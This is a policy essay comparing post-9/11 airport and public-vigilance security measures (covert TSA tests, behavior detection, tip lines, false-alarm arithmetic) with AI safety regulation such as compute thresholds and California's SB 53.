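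Checkpoints fail mainly because they cost $3.5 billion a year. They removed 3.5 percent of the risk, 50 times as much as behavior detection officers. Australia and Denmark screen passengers for about half the American cost, and at that price the ratio would be roughly 0.3, just short of the 0.33 threshold. These ratios exclude the time passengers spend in line and the deaths of travelers who drove instead.

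### Covert tests of the checkpoints

The estimate for checkpoints assumed that screeners would stop 30 percent of bombers. Some direct evidence came in 2015, when undercover staff tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through security. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials briefed on the results. One tester set off the metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

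The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, ran the tests. The full results are classified, but Inspector General John Roth described the design to a House committee in *TSA* (2015). His auditors tested the whole checkpoint under ordinary conditions, several times at each of eight airports of different sizes, some of which used private screeners. The results were consistent at every airport, and the causes of the failures included faulty technology, poor procedures and human error. Roth said his staff had found "layers of security simply missing".

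In 2013, TSA administrator John Pistole responded to earlier test failures by calling the testers "super terrorists" who knew the procedures exactly and could hide things better than any real attacker. That is a reasonable objection to tests by insiders, but Roth said the 2015 auditors had no special knowledge or training. They ran only seventy tests, but if those were typical, the true failure rate was probably above 85 percent. Lowering the success rate in Stewart and Mueller's model from 30 percent to 5 percent reduces the return on checkpoints and document checks to about four cents per dollar, close to that of behavior detection.

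Screeners had failed earlier tests too. In the book extract in Salon, Harvey Molotch cites a leaked report that screeners at Newark failed 20 of 22 tests in October 2006. After another round of tests in 2017, Fortune (2017) cited an ABC News source who put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 percent. The official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), gives no rate, but it lists weaknesses in staff performance, equipment and procedures and makes eight recommendations. A fall from 95 to 80 percent may mean that screening improved, or only that the auditors ran different tests.

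Roth (2016) called TSA's response to the 2015 tests significant, in contrast to its response to earlier rounds, and said TSA had begun making changes before the audit was final. *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified report that the Government Accountability Office issued in January 2019, found that TSA had also improved its own covert tests but still needed to do more to fix the weaknesses they exposed. These findings give mixed support to the prediction that weak measures outlast the evidence against them. The checkpoints stayed, but evidence that they worked badly can be a reason to repair them rather than remove them.

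### Watching passengers for signs of stress

Behavior detection is a clearer case of a program that continued without evidence that it worked. TSA deployed it at 42 airports in 2007, after a pilot that tested whether it was practical but not whether it was effective. Pairs of officers watched passengers in line, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who scored enough points were questioned and searched, which took 13 minutes on average. By 2012, TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports.

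GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reviewed four meta-analyses that pooled results from more than 400 studies. People who judged from behavior whether someone was lying were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Training did not seem to help. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact were only weakly linked to deception, and in some experiments liars moved their hands and feet less than people telling the truth.

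DHS's own study, conducted at 43 airports, compared 23,265 passengers chosen by the point system with 71,589 chosen at random and found that the system identified more high-risk passengers. GAO found several faults. The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random, so they may have searched them less thoroughly. Airports joined the study at different times of year, when the mix of passengers may have differed. The study also counted passengers as "high-risk" for such things as carrying a forged document or being arrested, and finding those people doesn't show that the system would find a terrorist. GAO concluded that the study could not establish whether the method worked and recommended that TSA limit the funding until it had better evidence, but DHS disagreed.

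The program still cost about $200 million a year in 2016, by Stewart and Mueller's figures, although GAO had first warned in 2010 that TSA had not validated the method before using it nationwide. Few passengers would have noticed if the spending had stopped.

Officials have sometimes stopped terrorists because of how they behaved, and Roth gives two examples. In 1999 a customs officer thought Ahmed Ressam was acting oddly and had his car searched, which revealed explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. In 2001 an immigration officer refused entry to Mohammed al Qahtani because his answers were evasive. The 9/11 Commission later identified him as the intended twentieth hijacker. The immigration officer was asking questions, and GAO found more promising research on some interview techniques than on observation alone. Israel interviews every passenger, but Pistole estimated it spends about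 ten times as much per passenger as the United States.

### The shoe rule

In December 2001 Richard Reid boarded a flight from Paris to Miami with explosives in his shoes. French police had questioned him the day before and let him travel. He could not light the fuse, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The TSA made shoe removal a general rule about five years later, according to The Daily Beast. The rule fits the prediction that officials design measures around the last event, but such a long delay is hard to attribute to panic.

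Stewart and Mueller thought the shoes-off rule made no difference to the overall risk, and noted that many European countries did without it. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended it on 8 July 2025. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that she was "fully confident" that newer screening technology would keep passengers safe. The inspector general's staff then tested the checkpoints covertly. They warned Noem's office in August, and a classified report in November found that many body scanners could not reliably detect threats hidden in shoes.

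The dispute became public in 2026. Noem testified that DHS had carried out all the report's recommendations. In a memo of 4 March, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this, according to The Daily Beast. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* called the end of the rule politically popular and asked whether it had outpaced the technology. In April Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that TSA reverse the policy, the first lawmaker to do so directly, according to WTOP (2026). By September TSA was considering whether to relax another rule and let passengers take full water bottles through some checkpoints, Margolis (2026) reported in *TSA weighs major change to frustrating airport security rule for some travelers*.

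This history complicates the critics' account. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, had argued that officials were too afraid of a bad public reaction to relax measures that weren't worth their cost. Noem relaxed the shoe rule, one of the best-known measures, and the public liked it. The rule that many took for theater may also have covered a real gap in the scanners. Even so, it was not necessarily good value, because bombs in shoes are rare and often fail. But such a gap matters more once plotters learn of it, and a model with fixed probabilities for each layer of security will tend to miss this.

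### Queues and staff entrances

Molotch's objection to checkpoints would apply even if they caught every weapon, because screening holds up a crowd of people who have not yet been searched. In Salon he calls this crowd "a security-generated target", often larger than the number of people on any one aircraft. He thinks governments concentrate security at airports partly because aircraft have narrow entrances where guards can stop people one at a time. A government gains nothing if an attacker kills the same number of people before the checkpoint instead of after it, whereas a bank may gain when its security drives robbers to a competitor.

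However, a bomb in a security line would kill only those near it, whereas a bomb on an aircraft may kill everyone aboard and a hijacked airliner can kill thousands on the ground. Screening may therefore save lives even if it moves an attack from the cabin to the line. Molotch's argument seems strongest as a reason to keep lines short. TSA PreCheck, which gives approved travelers a quicker search, can double the number of people a lane handles in an hour. Stewart and Mueller estimate that it also saves money and slightly improves security, because screeners can concentrate on everyone else. But the benefit depends on whom TSA approves. Roth reported that its rules had once given the quicker search to a felon convicted of violent crimes while he belonged to a domestic terrorist group.

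Attackers can also avoid the checkpoint. In 2016 an airport worker in Somalia gave a laptop containing a bomb to a passenger who had already cleared security. The bomb went off, but the aircraft survived. Stewart and Mueller estimate that an accomplice of this kind raises a bomber's chance of success from about one in 15 to nearly one in nine, and that screening every worker would remove most of that increase. In 2015, after taking 18 months to get permission, the inspector general compared the records of more than 900,000 airport workers with a government terrorism database and found 73 people with terrorism-related codes who held active passes.

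Weaknesses of this kind persist. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that auditors found TSA had failed to enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports, and that some workers kept their badges for months despite disqualifying notices. Passengers never see background checks, so neglecting them fits the prediction that governments favor visible measures, but it does not prove that money for the checks went to checkpoints instead. Governments also sometimes cut visible measures. In 2017, Congressman Bill Keating told ABC News that the government was cutting the VIPR patrols from 31 teams to eight.

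### What the estimates may leave out

Defenders of air marshals and behavior detection can fairly say that arrests are a poor measure of deterrence. Marshals made 59 arrests in their first years after 2001, none related to terrorism, but arrest figures can't include anyone the marshals deterred from attacking. Stewart and Mueller tried to account for deterrence by assigning half of each measure's cost to it and comparing only the other half with the plots the measure would stop. This works if a measure deters about as well as it disrupts, which they think is roughly true, but they acknowledge that it could understate the value of a conspicuous patrol. They also note that none of the 124 Islamist plots they counted in the United States after September 11 targeted an airliner there. If airport security did deter these plotters from attacking aircraft, many of them still planned to attack something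 else.

The measures may also work better together than the model allows. DHS officials made this argument after the 2015 tests, pointing to dogs and other layers beyond the checkpoint. Screening that keeps guns off an aircraft makes a marshal's job easier. But measures can also undermine each other, if passengers hold back because they expect a marshal to act. Stewart and Mueller answer that doubling or halving many of their probabilities hardly changes the overall result. This is a good defense of cutting a single weak program but a weaker one of cutting many at once, since halving the effectiveness of everything before boarding would double a bomber's chance of success, from about 7 to 14 percent. Intelligence cannot fully replace checkpoints either, since, as Roth pointed out, 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 11 had been unknown to the intelligence agencies.

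The cost of another attack is perhaps the most uncertain number. Stewart and Mueller put the losses from September 11 at up to $200 billion, including damage to the economy. Even if one hijacked aircraft could do that much harm, and air marshals reduced the risk by 2 percent, they would pay for themselves only if terrorists would otherwise succeed about once every three years. If a successful attack would otherwise come once a decade and marshals reduced the risk by 1 percent, the loss from an attack would have to reach $1.2 trillion to justify their cost.

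That figure is possible if it includes the government's response, since the United States spent more than $1 trillion extra on domestic security after 2001, in addition to the cost of the wars. Someone who expects the country to react the same way again has a better case for expensive precautions than the usual estimates suggest. But a larger loss raises the value of every measure against hijacking in the same proportion, so the doors and the folding barriers would still be the first things to buy.

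## Alerts, tip lines and avoided flights after 9/11

The estimates for airport security cover spending by governments and airlines. They mostly leave out the burden that constant vigilance puts on everyone else: police lose hours to false reports, people who drive because they are afraid to fly have accidents, and people tune out after too many warnings. Researchers have measured some of these effects, with uneven results, although the critics predicted that nobody would.

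### What the tips led to

In 2002 New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, began urging passengers, "If you see something, say something." Its later advertisements announced that 1,944 New Yorkers had done so in the previous year. The New York Sun's *The MTA Has a Message for Television Watchers* reports that a spokeswoman did not know how many calls had helped avert an attack or how many were false alarms. The New York Times's *In Response to M.T.A.’s ‘Say Something’ Ads, a Glimpse of Modern Fears* (2008) reports that officials could not say where the number came from.

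In *How Well "See Something, Say Something" Actually Works*, Schneier quotes police figures for the hotline from the Times. The hotline took 8,999 calls in 2006, of which 816 seemed serious enough to investigate. In 2007, up to early December, it took 13,473 calls, of which 644 merited investigation. Calls had risen by half, while the number worth investigating had fallen by a fifth. Two years is a short record, and the police may have become more selective, but we would expect this pattern if the advertisements mostly drew callers with weaker grounds for suspicion. Several callers reported men who appeared to be Muslim clicking hand-held counters on the subway, which the men were using to count prayers.

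Over the two years, the hotline led to 18 arrests, none with a direct connection to terrorism. Some callers reported people selling false identification or keeping illegal guns, and police charged at least five people with making false reports. According to a Cato Institute commentary, none of the city's much-publicized terrorism arrests in the following years appears to have come from the campaign.

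Many reports of suspicious activity also reach fusion centers, federally supported state and local offices that pool police and intelligence reports. In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a two-year inquiry into the centers. It found that they had threatened civil liberties while doing little to combat terrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). The subcommittee's staff read more than 600 reports from about a year of the centers' work and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. Security Magazine reported that one concerned a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. DHS could not say how much it had spent on the centers, and estimates ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

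DHS called the inquiry outdated and inaccurate, and said it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The department credited the centers with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. Dansky (2012), of the American Civil Liberties Union, recounts that the full Senate committee sided with the department against its own subcommittee.

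The department's *2018 National Network of Fusion Centers Final Report*, which uses the centers' own figures, counts 71,558 tips and leads that the centers vetted that year. They passed on about half to other agencies. Separately, the report counts 186 suspicious-activity reports that started or advanced an FBI investigation. This small number is a fair measure of how seldom a tip turns into a federal case, but not of all the centers' work, since most of the tips need not have had anything to do with terrorism.

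The FBI's own record looks better. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) examined about 124,000 assessments, which are preliminary inquiries that agents can open without specific evidence of a crime, often after a tip. Between 2018 and 2024, the FBI closed 86 percent of them without opening an investigation, so about one in seven led to one. But assessments cover all federal crimes, and supervisors had already thrown out weaker tips. More than a third of the assessments that did not lead to an investigation stayed open for over 60 days.

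Some of the burden falls on the people under suspicion. During an assessment, agents may follow someone in public or use informants. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026) reports that the FBI used assessments to examine over 1,000 journalists, religious organizations, politicians and others. According to GAO, these sensitive assessments led to investigations more often than other assessments did, so not all of them were baseless.

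### Why nearly every report is false

Even sensible callers would produce a record much like New York's, because real plots are so rare. Suppose the people of a large city notice a million odd things a year, and ten of them belong to real plots. People report 90 percent of the real ones and 1 percent of the innocent ones. The chance that a report is true is then

*P* = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

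where *b* is the share of odd things that are real (10 in a million), *s* is the chance that someone reports a real one (0.9) and *f* is the chance that someone reports an innocent one (0.01).

Although these callers keep quiet 99 times in 100 when nothing is wrong, the police still receive about 10,000 false reports along with nine true ones, so about one report in 1,100 is true. Real figures can be similar. During the Irish Republican Army's bombing campaign, the British public and transport staff reported 9,430 suspicious objects between 1991 and 1997, and the authorities prevented eight bombings, or one for about every 1,200 reports, though the two counts may cover different years. For the United States after 2001, Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *Chasing Ghosts*, cite more than 5,000 leads a day and estimate that one in 10,000 was not false, using assumptions they call very generous.

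Suppose a publicity campaign makes people readier to call, so that they report 95 percent of the real plots and 2 percent of the innocent oddities. Each year, the police hear of half a plot more, on average, and receive 10,000 more false reports. Each additional report has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being true. Advertising a tip line can therefore be a mistake even when the line itself is worth having.

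Sorting the reports helps a great deal. If a quick look lets the police dismiss 99 percent of the false reports while keeping 90 percent of the true ones, they are left with about eight true reports and 100 false ones, but they have also dismissed one real plot. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that blocks requests resembling an attacker's. If attackers are rare, most blocked requests will be harmless.

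### What bystanders have stopped

The best evidence for public vigilance comes from buses and railways. Jenkins and Butterworth (2018), in *Does “See Something, Say Something” Work?*, examined 5,372 attacks on surface transport worldwide from 1970 to 2017. People on the scene prevented 10.6 percent of them, nearly always by finding a bomb. In rich countries the figure was 14.2 percent. In September 2016 a pedestrian in New York reported a pressure cooker with wires sticking out, a few blocks from where a similar device had just wounded more than 30 people. The police dealt with it before it could explode.

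But "people on the scene" includes police and guards. Passengers, other citizens and transport employees made about a fifth of the finds, and in half the cases the finder is unknown. The finds that can be credited to these groups therefore amount to about 2 percent of all attacks, although the true share is probably higher. Jenkins and Butterworth say they did not evaluate any particular campaign, and their data begin three decades before New York's slogan.

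Their evidence supports asking people to look for abandoned objects more than asking them to judge strangers. An abandoned bag is fairly easy to recognize, and it can be checked without accusing anyone. But attackers can adapt. Londoners had learned to watch for abandoned parcels during the IRA's bombing campaign, and in July 2005 the bombers carried their explosives in backpacks. Some observers blamed fading alertness, eight years after the last bombing. Jenkins and Butterworth offer another explanation, that the public was looking for the wrong thing. This fits the prediction that officials prepare for the last attack.

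### Driving instead of flying

Fear of an attack can lead to deaths far from any attack. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared American road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years. Air travel had fallen sharply and road traffic had grown, most of all on rural interstates, where an increase in long-distance driving would be expected. Gigerenzer estimated that about 350 more people than usual had died on the roads. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the comparison to twelve months and estimated about 1,500 additional deaths, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked aircraft.

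*Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009), by the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, attributes 327 road deaths a month to the attacks in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all as the effect faded. The monthly figure is nearly three times Gigerenzer's. The economists used a regression to estimate how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, given the weather, the economy and existing trends. Nobody can observe that number, and the estimated toll depends heavily on the method used.

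The psychologist Jenny Su and colleagues disputed this explanation. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), they found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, with no matching rise in the distance people drove there. More of the drivers in fatal crashes in that region had been cited for alcohol or drugs, so Su and colleagues blamed stress. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in *9/11, Act II* (2012) that differences in how much driving increased best explained the regional pattern. Driving had grown most in states with more highways and cars per person, and closeness to New York mattered less. Driving instead of flying is therefore the likelier main cause, but stress may well have contributed to the deaths.

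Other countries did not necessarily react the same way. Spilerman and Stecklov (2009), in *Societal Responses to Terrorist Attacks*, cite a survey taken after the 2005 London bombings in which 32 percent of respondents said they intended to use trains and buses less, though intentions are weaker evidence than actual travel. Spaniards changed their travel habits relatively little after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and one researcher attributed this to their long experience of Basque terrorism.

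Most of these deaths resulted from the attacks and the fear they caused, and would have occurred even if the government had done nothing. Attributing deaths to a security measure requires separating its effect from that of the fear. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon tried to do this in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007), using five years of passenger numbers. They found that the screening of checked baggage, which spread across American airports in 2002, reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent overall and 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. Putting federal staff in charge of passenger checkpoints had little effect. They estimated that travelers who drove to avoid the inconvenience accounted for more than 100 road deaths in the last three months of 2002. This estimate is less certain than the finding about air travel because it also depends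 on an assumption about how many of the missing passengers drove.

### Warnings that wear out

Too many warnings may teach people to ignore them. The National Research Council's *Responses to Terrorism in the United States* (2002) argued that drills give people a sense of mastery and reduce deaths in an attack, but that too many drills make people indifferent, irritable and critical of the authorities. Warnings sent to people who are not at risk cause apathy and hostility, as do false alarms. A companion volume from the National Academies added that some people may try to disable warning devices. It recommended that officials issue unambiguous warnings in a moderate tone and tell people what to do.

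The council offered these as likely principles, but research on natural hazards only partly supports them. It cited *Crying Wolf* (1998), by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which studied coastal residents who were ordered to evacuate for two hurricanes in the same summer. The first order had proved unnecessary for many of them, but that had little influence on whether they left the second time. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found by contrast that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. One difference may be that people can watch a hurricane on television for days and judge the danger themselves, whereas they have only minutes to act on a tornado warning and must take it on trust. Terrorism alerts are closer to tornado warnings in this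 respect.

DHS's color-coded alert system did not follow most of the council's advice. From March 2002 it rated the danger of terrorism on a scale from green to red. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle color, and DHS rarely told the public what to look for when it changed the level to orange. In April 2011, after nine years, DHS replaced the colors with alerts that had to describe a threat, give advice and carry an expiry date. DHS had issued no alerts under the new system by December 2015, when it added a milder notice, the bulletin, for dangers too general to qualify for an alert.

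Vigilance can also burden the people whose job is safety. Molotch and his colleague Noah McClain spent two years studying the New York subway and interviewed more than 100 of its workers. In The Cairo Review's *Fortress New York*, Molotch writes that the workers did not take the anti-terrorism procedures seriously because they had better things to do. Subway trains hit 140 people in 2012 and killed 55 of them. Some "See Something" posters covered the windows through which station agents watched the platforms, and others competed with exit signs for attention. Molotch does not show that any of this caused a death, but it is a plausible case of displacement, with attention as the scarce resource.

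### When an alarm is worth raising

A police officer who checks a report that is almost certainly false may still be acting sensibly. An additional alarm is worth raising if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is true, *H* is the harm that acting on it would avert, and *C* is the full cost of checking it, including the cost to anyone wrongly suspected. The lowest chance worth checking is therefore *C*/*H*. If a check costs $1,000, the reports in the example above come out as follows.

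| Harm averted if the alarm is true | Lowest chance worth checking | Average report (1 in 1,100) | Extra report from the campaign (1 in 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | Just fails | Fails |
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | Passes | Fails |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 million | Passes | Passes |

The best defense of the tip lines is that thousands of wasted checks are justified if a single miss could be another September 11. The New York police defended their hotline in much these terms. But *H* has to be the harm averted by acting on a typical true report, not the worst harm anyone can imagine. Mueller and Stewart observe that most of the leads worth pursuing exposed plots that were trivial or only aspirational. Even when the threat is large, a warning averts very little harm if it gives people nothing useful to do.

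Wear changes the rule further. Suppose each false alarm slightly lowers the chance of stopping later plots, by an amount *δ*, and that *n* such plots are coming, each as harmful as the first. The condition becomes

(*p* − *nδ*) × *H* > *C*

If *nδ* is larger than *p*, the left side is negative and the alarm can't be justified however large *H* is, because a larger *H* also increases the harm from plots that tired watchers miss. In the example, the campaign exposed an extra half a plot a year. With ten plots a year, it would do more harm than good if its 10,000 false reports reduced the chance of stopping each plot by more than five percentage points. Nobody seems to have measured this reduction for a tip line.

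Officials have reason to apply a different rule, because they take the blame for a missed attack while other people bear much of the harm from a false alarm. An official at the FBI's threat center told a reporter that "it's the one you don't take seriously that becomes the 9/11". Taken literally, that would justify checking every report. Making checks cheaper is often better than either checking everything or ignoring more reports, since halving *C* makes it worthwhile to check reports that are half as likely to be true.

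## How to tell a symbolic requirement from a substantive one

Airport screening and tip lines left records of failed tests, arrests and missing passengers. Most AI safety rules are too new to have such a record, so judging them has to start with their design. A requirement is symbolic if a company can meet it without lowering the risk it targets. It is substantive if meeting it changes what the company builds, releases or does in a way that lowers that risk. Sociologists and safety researchers have studied for decades why organizations comply with rules in ways that achieve little, and their work suggests what to look for.

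### Why compliance can achieve little

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by American employers but did not spell out how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how employers filled this gap by writing antidiscrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up grievance procedures. These measures showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who was hired. She was interested in how regulated organizations respond to a law, whereas Murray Edelman had been interested in how a law calms the public.

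She called the offices and procedures symbolic structures but allowed that some were also effective, and courts had trouble telling which. In a later study of federal opinions from 1965 to 1999, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped write the standard by which courts judged them.

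In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how an organization can sustain a gap between its rules and its work, which is called decoupling. It adopts the policies that outsiders expect, lets its staff carry on as before, and avoids close inspection, which would expose the difference. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a less obvious version in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). An organization may carry out a policy faithfully, but the policy has little to do with the result it is meant to bring about. Bromley and Powell think that audits and demands for transparency have made it harder to ignore a policy and more common to follow one that doesn't work. An inspector who confirms that an AI company followed its safety procedure therefore still doesn't know whether the procedure improves safety.

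Drew Rae and David Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) draws a similar distinction in workplaces, between what people do in the name of safety, such as meetings, forms and audits, and whether the job itself hurts anyone. Some safety work changes physical conditions, but much of it reassures outsiders, satisfies the organization's own rules or expresses the belief that safety matters. Rae and Provan accept that an organization may need to serve these purposes to keep operating, but they warn against assuming that more safety work makes the job safer.

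*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing for AI are each technically possible, whether any agency has the staff to run them, and whether they would address the harm their supporters have in mind. It also points out that good aims can conflict. For example, a company needs data on people's race to test a system for racial bias, but privacy rules discourage it from collecting that data.

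A simple product shows how these failures combine. Let *c* be the share of the hazard that a rule covers, *k* the share of covered companies that do what it requires, and *e* the share of the risk that disappears when they do. The rule then lowers the total risk by

*c* × *k* × *e*

Neglect means a low *k*, and diligent futility means a low *e*. Suppose a rule covers half the hazard, 90 percent of companies obey, and obeying removes a tenth of the risk covered. The rule then reduces total risk by 4.5 percent. Fines heavy enough to make every company obey would increase the reduction only to 5 percent, whereas covering the whole hazard, or doubling the effect of obeying, would increase it to 9 percent. Legislators who respond to a weak rule by increasing the penalty may be changing the wrong factor.

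Five questions follow from this research.

1. Does the rule's trigger track the hazard? A rule that applies to the wrong models cannot help much, however strict it is.
2. By what mechanism does compliance lower harm? Someone should be able to name the decision that would come out differently.
3. Can a developer fail, and does failure stop anything? If dangerous models pass a test as often as safe ones, nobody learns anything from a pass.
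4. Does someone independent check, with power to penalize? Without a check, a company can do as Meyer and Rowan described.
5. What does the rule cost or displace? Safety staff who spend their week on forms are not spending it on the model.

A rule can still be substantive if it has a bad answer to one question. A reinforced cockpit door protects the pilots even if no one inspects it again, because it directly blocks intruders. When a rule's mechanism is less direct, the answers to the other questions matter more.

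### Compute thresholds as a trigger

Several AI laws apply only above a compute threshold, which is a set number of training operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count includes work done before release to make the model more capable, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model just as risky.

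California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. It was amended to bring it closer to SB 53 and now largely follows California's way of counting.

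What a law counts can decide whether it applies. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token, or word fragment, of text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

operations. That is just under California's line and far over Europe's. Another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, and SB 53 would apply.

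The higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, misses many leading models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, which quotes Anthropic as adding that many models used "considerably less". A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may still be over the threshold.

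If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but most of the models it released are not covered by the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A less willing company with equally efficient methods could legally withhold them, and a smaller one might train a very capable model without being subject to the law at all.

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to danger over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The threshold therefore covers the training runs that use the most compute, which are not always the most dangerous ones.

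Defenders of compute thresholds treat them as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using them to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, and an official can check the estimate against records of chip use. The filter also spares thousands of small developers from having to prove their models harmless. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that until governments can evaluate models well, compute and cost thresholds "may be the only tenable proxy available". Casper and his coauthors argue that if the filter catches a harmless model, the company only has to do a little unnecessary paperwork.

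This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too much. Kaplan's disclosure raises the opposite complaint, that they catch too little, and an error of that kind leaves the government with no report about a capable model. But the argument of Casper and colleagues also supports a lower threshold. If needless paperwork is only a small burden, a legislature can risk requiring more of it, and Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ would probably catch many of the models that California's misses. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review its definitions every year, which gives California a regular opportunity to lower its threshold.

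Others would change the unit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, as Kaplan recounts. Loss is the model's average surprise at each token of a text it has not seen:

Loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Companies would agree on limits and promise not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Unlike a count of operations, loss falls when methods improve, so an efficient developer could not slip under the limit. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. One limitation is plain from the definition, since loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that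 teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

A law could also regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with rules that would be triggered by, for example, a company's spending on AI research. Such a law would cover every model from a large developer, however little it spent training them, but would miss a small developer with a dangerous model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in which rules pass.

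The more closely a requirement's trigger tracks the hazard, the harder the trigger is to measure. Officials can verify from records how much compute was used to train a model, but they need skilled testers and a cooperative developer to establish whether the model could help someone build a weapon. It probably makes sense to use a low compute threshold for light duties such as registration, and tests of the model's abilities for more demanding ones.

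### What SB 53 asks of developers

SB 53 targets catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this covers the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, $1 billion in damage, and dangers such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, and a model that evades its developer's control. The law imposes four main duties.

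| Duty | How it might lower harm | How a developer can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (large developers only) | The state can hold the company to its own promises | Publishes none, or breaks its own |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Outsiders can compare and criticize | Publishes none, or misleads readers |
| Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Officials can respond | Reports late or not at all |
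| Protect certain employees who report dangers | Staff can reveal what the company left out | Retaliates |

All four depend on other people's reactions. A published risk assessment makes people safer only if a customer, journalist, investor or official acts on it, or if the company behaves better because it expects them to. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* doubts that this will happen, pointing out that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. But that standard is too high, since a label could improve some people's diets without ending obesity.

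Better evidence is hard to get even in simple cases. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent after Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in their windows. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) reexamined the data and attributed the apparent fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region, which had inflated the starting figure. If researchers cannot agree on whether hygiene grades prevent food poisoning, they will struggle to show that a long technical document prevents a catastrophe that has never happened.

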